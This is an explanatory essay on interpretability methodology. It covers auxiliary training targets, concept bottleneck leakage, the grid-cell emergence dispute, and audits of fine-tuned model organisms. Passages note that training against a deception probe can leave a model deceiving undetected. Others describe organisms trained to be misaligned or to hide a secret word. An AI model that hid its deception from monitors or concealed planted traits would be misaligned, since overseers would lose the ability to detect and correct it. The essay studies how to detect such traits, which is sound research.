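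KataGo also receives some concepts directly in its input, which marks stones with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points), stones that the opponent can capture in a "ladder" sequence, and provably safe areas. A probe for any of these concepts might recover only the input, rather than anything the network computed.

These auxiliary targets helped the main task, unlike the chess head. After about two days of training, KataGo was rated 1329 Elo with the ownership and score targets and 1139 without them. Wu estimates that training to the lower rating took 1.65 times as long without them. His explanation is that a game's result is one noisy bit, whereas the ownership target shows which part of the board the network misjudged. A next-token loss already gives the chess models feedback at every move, which may be why the extra head helped them so little. The KataGo comparison removed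 ownership and score together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The two targets also differ in whether KataGo uses them during play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the ownership and opponent-move outputs as training aids that are not used in actual games. KataGo does use the predicted score, because Wu's search adds a bonus for winning by more points. A probe's accuracy therefore won't show whether an auxiliary output is used in play.

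AlphaZero provides a better test of emergence. It learned chess from self-play, with a policy head to predict good moves and a value head to predict the result. It never saw a human game or a label for a human concept. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained sparse linear probes (with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero) on its activations. They took concepts from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. They probed every layer at many stages of training.

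For many concepts, probes did better on AlphaZero's internal layers than on the raw board input. The researchers also trained probes on random targets, to check that the activations didn't make any labelling easy to fit. They point out that even an untrained network expands its input into far more numbers, which can make probing easier, so comparing with the same network early in training is more informative. Probes began to detect many concepts at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast, and a second training run showed much the same pattern.

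Some of these concepts are closer to the training targets than others. Stockfish's total score estimates who is winning, and the value head learned to predict who would win, so the correlated-concept bound may account for much of a probe's success. Material (the value of each side's pieces) similarly predicts the result well, and it is nearly explicit in the input. Successful probes for king safety and mobility are more convincing. McGrath and colleagues add that their reconstructions were incomplete and that their probes measured correlation, not causation.

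*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network trained to continue lists of Othello moves without being shown the board. A non-linear probe could still read the board from its activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that this probe's error was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on one with random weights. Changing the activations to represent a different board also changed the predicted moves, which is evidence that the network uses this representation to predict moves.

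Linear probes did poorly at first, when researchers labelled each disc black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer. Converting "mine" into "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a single linear readout can't combine the two facts.

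A high score can also reflect what the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe's score s with a floor, the score that simple facts about the input can achieve, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input:

U = (s − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A value near 0 means the probe adds nothing beyond the simple facts. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on the Othello board, using floors computed from the input text alone. Some claims held up, but the text largely explained the results behind others. The choice of floor matters in Othello because discs change colour but never leave the board, so the list of moves alone shows which squares are occupied. A probe that only separates occupied from empty squares therefore shows very little.

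Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, and the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking at least part of the board helps the network predict well. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) therefore separates out the squares that have no effect on the next legal moves. The loss for the next move doesn't directly reward information about those squares, yet probes can find some of it. The paper attributes this to the network computing information in advance for later moves and reusing the same circuits for different purposes. It also reviews evidence that the board representation is fragile, particularly when two different boards allow the same moves.

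Later work has kept the original training setup. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) studies an eight-layer Othello-GPT trained only on the moves of 20 million random games. These networks are useful for studying emergence because they are trained without board labels. The chess experiment shows how easily adding such labels would have made them unsuitable for that purpose.

### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

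An auxiliary head sits beside the path from input to output. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts the labelled concepts on that path:

x → c → y.

One network maps the input x to concept scores c, and another predicts the answer y from c. For a photograph of a bird, c might include scores for "black bill" and "yellow belly", and y might be the species. Training uses one loss for the concepts and another for the answer. Developers can train both networks together or train the concept network first.

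In this design, the answer has to pass through the concept scores, which settles part of the question of whether the model uses the concepts. But the scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a dataset, then trained a network on the rest to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true labels were always "no". A second network used these two outputs to predict whether each digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time. The true labels would have given 50%.

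The outputs were probabilities, so they leaked information about the digit's shape. A digit that looked slightly like a 4 got a different score from one that looked nothing like a 4. The concept network was trained separately, without the odd/even task, but this did not prevent leakage.

Training the concept layer and the final classifier together can make concept scores carry more information beyond their named concepts. In one experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the numbers. Given the correct yes/no labels for those two concepts, a standard network reached an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" one) of 0.875, the theoretical limit for those inputs. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two concept scores also contained information about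 the missing number. Each score could predict the sign of that number with an AUC of about 0.75.

Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra unlabelled unit to learn the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably. Removing correlations between the concept representations didn't stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces what can leak, but in their tests a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts still captured a surprising amount of information about the images.

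A bottleneck can also learn the wrong concept while predicting the labels well. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a bird photograph and found that a trained concept model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of those attributes, confidence remained high after they removed the whole head.

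They investigated why using computer-generated scenes, where they could control how often two shapes appeared together. When spheres and rings always occurred together in training, the network detected rings with 99% accuracy on new scenes where the two were independent, but spheres with 43% accuracy. It had apparently learned to recognise rings and used them to predict both shapes. Test scenes with the original correlation would not have revealed this failure.

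Both experiments are consistent with the auxiliary-loss guarantee, which covers only agreement with the labels on similar data. They show that a unit can predict the label "sphere" without meaning sphere. Giving extra weight to training images that contain only one of the two shapes produced promising early results, but this requires a dataset with such images.

### A language model with 33,000 labelled concepts

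Developers have now applied the bottleneck idea to a general language model. Guide Labs, an interpretability company, released an 8-billion-parameter model in February 2026 and described it in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). The technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives the training loss as

L = L_task + Σ λ_j·L_interp,j.

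The additional terms reward the model for matching concept labels, for keeping its components separate, and for explaining its predictions through concepts.

No suitable labels existed for so much text, so the company generated them. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 500 million tags, which the researchers merged into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label the rest of the training text. The concepts range from broad topics to style, such as a formal tone.

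All of these concepts are supervised with labels from another model. Suppose Steerling matched the annotator on 90% of passages, and the annotator matched a careful human reader on 90% (both figures are invented for illustration). The correlated-concept bound would then guarantee only an 80% match between Steerling and the human. Madsen and colleagues checked the annotations against human ratings, but they set a lenient pass mark of 2 out of 5, which meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

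Steerling's concepts have one clear advantage over the chess models' board. Its concept layer sits directly before the output head, and the score for a possible next token y is a sum,

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is concept c's contribution and ρ(y) is whatever remains. Setting a concept's contribution to zero therefore changes the score by a known amount. Madsen and colleagues criticise ordinary probes because they show that information is decodable and not that the model uses it, and for the final step of the computation their design does solve that problem.

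They also acknowledge that if ρ(y) accounts for most of the sum, the sum is exact but explains little. Leakage is also possible. In their example, a unit labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The sum would then include the unit's effect correctly, but the unit's label would be incomplete.

One of Madsen and colleagues' main findings, which they call surprising, is that larger models' representations are more disentangled and better aligned with human concepts. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied more on concepts than on the remainder. But the training loss rewards much of what these measures capture, and larger models usually get better at what their training rewards. The result is useful evidence that the method scales, but weak evidence that larger language models would converge on human concepts without the labels.

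Steerling also has unlabelled units that can learn other concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports coherence scores mostly between 0.35 and 0.45 for the labelled concepts and between 0.20 and 0.30 for those learned by the unlabelled units, though the two sets of scores overlapped substantially. This weakly suggests that coherent concepts can form without their own labels. However, the unlabelled units were trained in a network shaped by 33,000 labels, so they can't substitute for a model trained without those labels.

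### When a probe's score is part of the training signal

In the cases so far, training rewards a readout for being correct. Developers can also reward or penalise the score itself, for instance by lowering a language model's reward when a deception probe gives a high reading. The two practices are closely related. In the comments on his essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes agrees that there is no sharp line between a probe wrapped around a model and an auxiliary output head.

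Once a probe's score has been used as a training target, a good score is weak evidence about the concept, because training could have changed either the concept or only how the activations register on that probe. If a deception probe stops detecting deception, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now encode deception somewhere the probe can't read.

Byrnes accepts this argument against simply training today's language models on such probes. He defends a narrower possibility, in which the reward depends on a probe but training cannot directly alter the part of the system that the probe reads. He thinks the human brain does something similar when a person feels bad thinking about a distant friend who is suffering. He acknowledges that this blocks only the most direct way to evade the probe. If the system happens to deceive someone in a way that the probe misses, the reward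 can still make it more likely to do so again.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used internal scores to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits. One of their methods replaces the ordinary reward r with

r′ = r − λ·s,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the trait. The score can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or a direction in the activations.

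The researchers tested this and three other methods by planting traits, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. They altered the examples for 5% of prompts, first in ordinary fine-tuning and then in preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Without a countermeasure, the model picked up each trait. Subtracting the score substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts.

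To decide whether the method had worked, Bhalla and colleagues sampled responses to two sets of prompts and measured what percentage a judge considered to express the trait. This measure is independent of the score s, so it could reveal a failure that s would miss. If training had only changed how the model represents formality so that the probe no longer detected it, the model would still write formally, and the judge could notice. But the judge sees only text, so the result supports a claim about behaviour, not about whether the model still represents the trait internally.

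## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

In most of the cases so far, researchers looked for a concept that had its own label, or something close to one. Training can also produce a finding that nobody labelled, if the labels have a structure that the network must copy to match them. The fullest example comes from computational neuroscience, where several groups reported that networks trained to keep track of their position develop units resembling the brain's grid cells. They took this as a clue to why animals have grid cells. Critics replied that the units came mainly from the outputs the researchers had chosen to train on, not from the navigation task.

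### Path integration and the original claim

An animal walking in the dark can estimate where it is by adding up its own movements, which is called path integration. Place cells, which are nerve cells in the hippocampus, each fire when the animal is at one or several spots in a room. Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Each spot has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module share a spacing and an orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

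In 2018, Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network (one that carries activations from each time step to the next) to path-integrate. They wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it further in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). The 2023 paper's first highlight is that networks trained to path-integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. This emergence claim is ambitious, since it suggests that brains have grid cells because path integration calls for them.

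In these experiments, a simulated animal wanders around a square box 2.2 metres wide. At each step the network receives the animal's velocity **v**_t and updates its activations,

**r**_(t+1) = f(**J** **r**_t + **M** **v**_t),

where **J** and **M** are learned weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. A linear readout of **r** then has to match a target that encodes the animal's position. The obvious target would be a pair of coordinates. Sorscher and colleagues instead used the activity of 512 simulated place cells scattered over the box. The cell centred at **c**_i has the target activity

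p_i(**x**) = exp(−‖**x** − **c**_i‖² / 2σ₁²) / Z₁ − exp(−‖**x** − **c**_i‖² / 2σ₂²) / Z₂,

where Z₁ and Z₂ make each term sum to 1 across all the place cells. Each term is a softmax, so the target is known as a difference of softmaxes. With σ₁ at 20 cm and σ₂ at 40 cm, it looks like a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of negative values, which neuroscientists call a centre-surround shape.

After training, the researchers map each hidden unit's average activity across the box. They then give each map a grid score, which is high if the map's autocorrelation (its similarity to shifted copies of itself) matches itself better when rotated by 60 and 120 degrees than by 30, 90 or 150.

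### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often training networks on path integration produces grid cells in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the nonlinear function, the optimizer, the random seed and the target. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold.

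Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, and about 10% of those had at least one grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The 10% depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it should not be read as a natural frequency. They probably raised it by concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, and by counting any network with even one grid-like unit.

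The comparison between targets is more informative. Networks learned to path-integrate whether the target was a pair of coordinates, a distance and angle, a set of plain Gaussian bumps or a difference of softmaxes. Grid-like units appeared with any regularity only for the difference of softmaxes. Even small changes to its formula mattered. Earlier papers had described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes, and when Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version in the text, no grids formed. (The 2023 paper by Sorscher and colleagues gives the softmax formula in its methods.)

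The target also set the spacing of the grid. Wider place fields gave wider spacing, and almost every network had a single grid module. The programmer had effectively chosen the spacing, so it was not a prediction about the brain.

In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues started from the settings that worked best and made the place cells more realistic. Real place cells have firing fields of different sizes, and many have several fields. So the researchers gave each simulated cell a random number of fields, four on average, with widths between 6 cm and 1 metre. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grid cells disappeared.

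### How the target produces a grid

The explanation for these results comes largely from Sorscher and colleagues' own theory. Write the target as a matrix **P**, with a row for each location and a column for each place cell, and the hidden units' activity as a matrix **G** with the same rows. If the columns of **G** are orthogonal and have length 1, the best linear readout leaves an error of

‖**P** − **G****G**^T**P**‖².

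This is smallest when the columns of **G** span the leading eigenvectors of **Σ** = **PP**^T. Each entry of **Σ** measures how similar the target is at two locations, and the leading eigenvectors are the patterns across the box that account for most of the target.

If the place cells cover the box evenly and all have the same shape, the similarity between two locations depends only on their separation. The eigenvectors are then approximately plane waves, or regular stripes, and a wave of frequency k accounts for an amount |p̃(k)|², where p̃ is the Fourier transform of one place cell's activity. For a plain Gaussian of width σ, this amount is proportional to exp(−σ²k²), which is largest at k = 0. That is a flat pattern with no stripes at all. For a difference of softmaxes, ignoring the walls,

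p̃(k) ∝ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2).

The two terms cancel at k = 0, and both fade at high frequencies, so the power peaks in between, at

k*² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

With widths of 12 and 24 cm, k* is about 8 radians per metre. This corresponds to stripes 78 cm apart, or a hexagonal grid with about 90 cm between neighbouring peaks. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. In a real box the figures shift somewhat, because only certain wavelengths fit between the walls.

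Stripes with this spacing fit the target equally well whichever way they run, so the best frequencies form a ring in the two-dimensional Fourier plane. Any mixture of waves from the ring, even an irregular one, is equally accurate. In Sorscher and colleagues' approximation, requiring that activity not be negative favours sets of three waves whose frequency vectors sum to zero. Three vectors of equal length can do that only if they form an equilateral triangle, so the waves are three sets of stripes that cross at 60 degrees and add up to a hexagonal lattice.

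This derivation does not use velocity. In their 2019 paper, Sorscher and colleagues also trained a single-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and had no movements to integrate. It developed the same kinds of pattern as the recurrent networks. Wide Gaussian place cells gave square grids, centre-surround cells gave irregular patterns, and centre-surround cells with nonnegative activity gave hexagonal grids. Hexagonal units can therefore form without a navigation task, and changing the target can eliminate them even when the task stays the same.

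The theory describes the best solution to a simplified problem, and training does not always find it. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks in 1,086 runs with difference-of-Gaussians targets that met the theory's conditions and closely resembled the successful softmax target. Only one run matched the softmax networks' grid scores, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did not. The ring of Fourier power therefore makes grid cells possible but, unlike an auxiliary head, does not guarantee that researchers will find them.

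This is still supervision circularity, and testing on new simulated walks would not expose it. Researchers can't simply remove the labels to create a control model, because a network without a position target would have no training signal for the task. They have to replace the target with another one.

### The defence

Sorscher and colleagues had acknowledged the target's role. In their 2019 paper they wrote that the grid structure "depends sensitively" on the shape of the place cells' activity, and in the short summary of their 2023 paper they called centre-surround outputs essential. They also found that the grid-like units of Banino and colleagues scored no higher than random maps whose fine detail had been filtered out. They conceded that the existence of grid cells does not by itself imply path integration, citing an earlier network that formed grids without it.

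Sorscher and colleagues regard nonnegative firing and centre-surround outputs as simple biological constraints. If both are facts about the brain, showing that they and path integration together produce grid cells would be a real discovery. The centre-surround constraint is the weaker of the two, because recorded place cells do not show the ring of inhibition it assumes. Sorscher and colleagues reply in part that their place cells are only a teaching signal, and that any stable set of spatial responses with the same correlations would also produce grid cells. That makes the theory more general, but it still requires something in the brain to have those correlations.

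Sorscher and colleagues also tested whether their networks use the grid units. When they removed the units with the highest grid scores, the network's position estimates became much worse. Removing the lowest-scoring units had little effect. But they read the network's position from its most active output place cell, and the grid units feed directly into those outputs, so the removal could have damaged either the tracking of position or the final readout. Later experiments by other groups, discussed below, make damage to the readout more plausible.

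The networks' resemblance to real brains is weaker evidence than it seems. Sorscher and colleagues used their units' maps to predict the maps of 778 neurons recorded in rats, and did almost as well as when they used another animal's neurons. But they also reported that random artificial maps, which shared only the means and correlations of the real recordings, did almost as well too. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such predictions succeed largely because trained networks provide many varied patterns for a regression to combine. They found that networks with higher-dimensional activity predicted recordings from mice better, but cautioned that this evidence was preliminary.

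### The 2023 rejoinder

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply in November 2022. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarize and answer its main points in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Sorscher and colleagues treated the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the existing theory accounted for the new results. They also maintained that grids tolerate changes in the target's width and that plain Gaussian targets can produce lattices under the right settings.

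The two sides disagreed about width because they tested different ranges. The reply varied the width from 11 to 13 cm and found stable grids. The critics varied it from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids often vanished. They repeated their sweep with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, and got the same result. Both observations can be true, but a range of 2 cm is too narrow to show that the grids are robust to changes in width.

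For Gaussian targets, the reply came with new code that did produce square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate architecture with a 50% dropout rate, which switches off a random half of the relevant units at each training step. When they lowered the dropout rate or the learning rate, or changed the optimizer, the lattices disappeared, though the network could still track position well.

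They also trained the simpler architecture on Gaussian place cells of widths from 5 to 50 cm. For comparison, they smoothed random noise and set negative values to zero where the network did the same. Smooth random maps contain blobs, and some blobs will fall in a roughly hexagonal arrangement by chance, so we should expect a few high grid scores. The trained networks scored lower than the noise at almost every level of smoothing. Like Rubinov's benchmark models, this baseline keeps a property we would expect anyway, in this case the smoothness of any map of position.

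Schaeffer and colleagues object that the choices that mattered for grid cells did nothing for path integration, and that researchers seem to have made them to obtain grid cells. They reject the description of this as a complaint about tuning, since every deep network needs some. The published record doesn't establish what anyone intended, but it does show that the choices had little effect on navigation and a large effect on the grids.

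### What path integration still explains

In a recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) are more favourable to path integration. They consider the fine-tuning objection "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the required settings. They see the centre-surround target as a bigger problem because nobody has observed it in place cells.

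Their main argument concerns the orientation of the grids. When networks without a navigation task learn to encode centre-surround place cells, their hexagonal units fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which does not happen in real modules. When a recurrent network also has to path-integrate, the units line up and form a single module. Intuitively, this is because when every cell's map is a shifted copy of the same lattice, the currently active cell and the animal's movement are enough to determine which cell should be active next. With rotated lattices, the next cell would also depend on the animal's position in the room.

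Path integration therefore contributes to the result in a way that the simple Fourier account misses. The target supplies the repeating pattern and its spacing, the nonnegative activity makes the pattern hexagonal, and the navigation task aligns it. Schaeffer and colleagues also accept that path integration plays some role. In separate work, they trained networks to path-integrate and to spread their internal codes efficiently, with no place-cell target, and obtained several grid-cell modules at once. That is better evidence than the original experiments, although the researchers chose those training losses knowing what grid cells look like.

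Dorrell and Whittington's review also complicates the ablation result by describing two later studies of standard recurrent networks in which a different population of units, with striped maps, seemed to do the path integration. The networks could still track position without their grid cells. One explanation is that the striped units handle movement along separate directions, and the network then combines them into hexagonal units because the target rewards this. If so, a network may navigate well and contain aligned grid cells without using them to navigate.

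The journal *eLife* published the peer reviews alongside the article. Reviewers thought that Dorrell and Whittington had overstated how firmly animal experiments link grid cells to path integration, and the two agreed to moderate their wording. One reviewer also raised the circularity problem. Researchers who adjust a model's settings until grid cells appear can't easily use the same model to infer what grid cells are for.

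Dorrell and Whittington responded that they never found the 2022 critique as damning as the critics did, because a model that works only for certain settings is a theory restricted to those settings. This is a good defence of the theory as a possible description of the brain, but a poor defence of the networks as evidence for it. If researchers kept the settings that gave grid cells, grid cells were almost certain to appear in those networks whether or not path integration explains them in animals. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist quoted by the McGovern Institute, calls this "postdiction" and considers it weaker than training a network first and then checking its prediction in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington do agree with the critics that researchers should sweep the parameters and state how the results limit the claim.

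### Varying the target while holding performance fixed

The dispute suggests a test for any claim that a task leads networks to form a particular internal structure. Interpretability researchers can choose several training targets that could each teach the task, set a minimum level of performance in advance, and train networks on each target with several random seeds. They can then compare how often the structure appears across targets, counting only the networks that reach the minimum.

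Suppose a language model learns to rate the plausibility of statements from 1 to 5, and its activations for the five ratings lie at even intervals along a line. Because the labels were already an evenly spaced scale, this result doesn't show that judging plausibility requires an internal scale. To test where the spacing came from, researchers could train a second model to pick the more plausible of two statements, and a third to output an arbitrary symbol for each rating, such as a colour name. If all three rank new statements equally well but only the first has evenly spaced activations, the spacing probably came from the numbers. If all three have evenly spaced activations, the task becomes a better explanation.

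The networks must perform comparably, because otherwise a missing structure may only mean that a network learned the task badly. The 2022 study used a 10 cm threshold for this reason. Comparing networks with nearly equal errors would be even better, since two networks can pass the same threshold with considerably different errors. Performance should also be measured on the task itself rather than by training loss, because losses for different targets are on different scales.

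Every target imposes some structure, including coordinates and Gaussian bumps. If a pattern appears under only one target, the explanation must include that target. A pattern that appears under several quite different targets is more likely to come from the task or from something else the networks share, such as their architecture. The single-layer network keeps the target but drops the task, so it let the grid-cell researchers see how much of the pattern the target could produce alone. Without it, they could have shown only that the target was necessary.

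## Fine-tuning labels and models trained to have a known trait

To test an interpretability method, researchers need a model with a known trait. They usually fine-tune an ordinary language model until it shows a chosen trait, such as believing falsehoods about baking cakes, and then check whether the method can find it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Researchers know the trait is present because they trained the model to have it, but they don't know whether the method would also find a trait that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. If fine-tuning leaves its own marks in the activations, a method can pass the test by detecting those marks.

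### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read back

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 40,000 documents about baking. Words such as "oven" and "flour" are more common throughout these documents than in ordinary text. The model can reduce its loss by adding much the same vector to its activations on every input to make such words more likely. This is simpler than learning to check first whether each passage is about baking, and training does not penalise it because the dataset contains no text about anything else.

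Someone who has copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning can recover that vector by averaging. For a text x, write the change in activations at some position as

**h**_tuned(x) − **h**_base(x) = **a** + **e**(x),

where **a** is the average change over ordinary text and **e**(x) is whatever is peculiar to x. If **e** has a standard deviation of s in each coordinate, its average over N independent texts has a standard deviation of s/√N. With 10,000 texts that is s/100, so even a shift much smaller than the variation between texts stands out.

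Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on narrowly bad advice, such as risky investment tips, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

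The researchers ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through each model before and after its fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens and averaged the difference at each position. They interpreted the resulting vectors in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts a vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, so the next word it produces is a rough translation of the vector. The second, steering, adds the vector to the model's activations while it writes. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer featured cat coffee.

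Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of organism. To test whether these readings were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A comparison agent got ordinary chat answers instead. Both agents could send a limited number of further prompts to the models, and a grader with the correct answer scored their answers from 1 to 5.

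| Agent's evidence | Further prompts allowed | Organisms graded 2 or more (broad objective) | Organisms graded 4 or more (specific details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings therefore made the agent more than twice as likely to name the broad objective and about 30 times as likely to get the details right. The second ratio is fragile because the success rate without the readings was only 1%. The first is reliable, but grade 2 is easy to reach. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the agent only had to name the topic of cake baking, which a constant shift would be expected to reveal. It usually missed most of the details.

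To find out what the shift does, Minder and colleagues removed it while the model was running. Writing **δ** for the average difference, they took the part of the tuned model's activations that lies along **δ** and replaced it with the corresponding part from the base model:

**h̃** = **P** **h**_base + (**I** − **P**) **h**_tuned, where **P** = **δδ**^T / ‖**δ**‖².

They did this with three small models, each fine-tuned on three different sets of false facts. On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement made all three models' predictions worse, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models' predictions better, as one would expect if the shift was a form of overfitting. The Gemma model's predictions got slightly worse on ordinary text, but they got about as much worse when the researchers replaced unrelated directions, so that result is little evidence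 for or against overfitting.

If this explanation is right, the shift should shrink when the training data include other subjects, because pushing every input towards baking words would then worsen predictions on the other text. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and added ordinary web text. One web passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. However, adding web text also made training less effective at instilling the false facts in the Llama model and, to a lesser degree, in the other two models. A weaker trait is harder to find, so the experiment can't fully separate hiding a trait from failing to instil it properly.

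### One trait planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, addressed this problem by matching models on how strongly they showed the trait. They planted three harmless traits in two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The traits were a set of eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military.

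The researchers used three kinds of training data. Demonstrations are conversations in which the model shows the trait, documents are articles and advertisements that convey it indirectly, and preference pairs set a response with the trait against one without it. They trained on each kind either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, for a total of six methods. For a seventh, "integrated" method, they altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs from OLMo's original training, then reran that entire stage of training. Of the seven methods, this one is closest to how a model might acquire a trait by accident.

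To match the models for trait strength, the researchers measured how often each one showed its trait on relevant prompts, then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data. The integrated OLMo models gave a false cake fact in 30.6% of responses, favoured Italian food in 11.5% and brought up submarines in 80.5%. Nearly all the other OLMo versions were within 6 percentage points of these rates. Including some repeats, there were 61 models. The researchers then trained 96 more by distillation, in which a fresh student model learns from a teacher model's responses. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, and the researchers matched the students for trait strength too.

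Four interpretability methods were then used to look for the traits: activation oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens applies a model's own output layer to activations from an earlier layer, to see which words they make most likely. The Jacobian lens does the same but first accounts for the effect of the remaining layers. In the main tests, each method was applied to the difference between the organism and the model it came from, and the prompts were unrelated to the trait.

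Activation oracles gave the widest set of results, because the researchers ran them on every model:

| Models | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Models with integrated training | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of demonstration-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

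These models show their traits about equally often, so the differences must come mostly from how training planted the trait. The logit lens produced an even larger spread. For the submarine trait in OLMo's last layer, the total probability it gave to relevant words averaged 0.687 for the model trained only on demonstrations, 0.208 for the one trained only on preference pairs and 0.034 for the integrated one. The highest average is about twenty times the lowest, although all three models mention submarines in 75% to 81% of their responses. The Jacobian lens gave similar results, partly because it is identical to the logit lens in the last layer. To test steering, an investigator guessed the trait from the altered text and a judge scored the guess from 1 to 5. Integrated models scored lowest or second lowest for every trait, as they did with the oracles.

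In one exception, the logit lens scored the integrated OLMo model highest on the Italian food trait. That score may not mean much, because it came from the middle layer, where the researchers report that none of the Italian food results rose above their estimate of noise. Distillation also failed to hide traits when the teacher was an ordinary model that was only prompted to show the trait. Activation oracles did well on the students of these teachers, but some of those students also showed the trait on irrelevant prompts or revealed it in their ordinary text.

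Szablewski and colleagues found mixing in unrelated data much less reliable than Minder and colleagues had. In eight comparisons using OLMo models and activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially twice, raised it substantially twice and made little difference in the other four. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed models until the trait was as strong as in the unmixed ones. Their filler data were also less varied than they intended, since about 36% of the main source was duplicates. The two studies also used different methods to read the activations, so these results don't overturn the earlier one for document-trained models.

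All these figures come from small models and mild traits. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the scores little, so the spread is probably not due to chance, though the researchers had the resources to run this check for only one trait. Access to the original model mattered far more. When they applied the logit lens to the finished submarine model alone, the result fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001. An auditor who can't obtain an earlier version of a model should expect results closer to the lower number.

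### Harder to read does not always mean more realistic

Fine-tuning may make some traits hard to read by damaging the model, which is no more realistic than leaving an artificially obvious trace. The model organisms whose traits are hardest to find are therefore not necessarily the best. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested 19 of the OLMo models from the lottery study for general knowledge, chat quality and how natural their reasoning looked. Traits were easier to find with the logit lens in models that had stayed closer to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.76 for general knowledge and 0.61 for chat quality.

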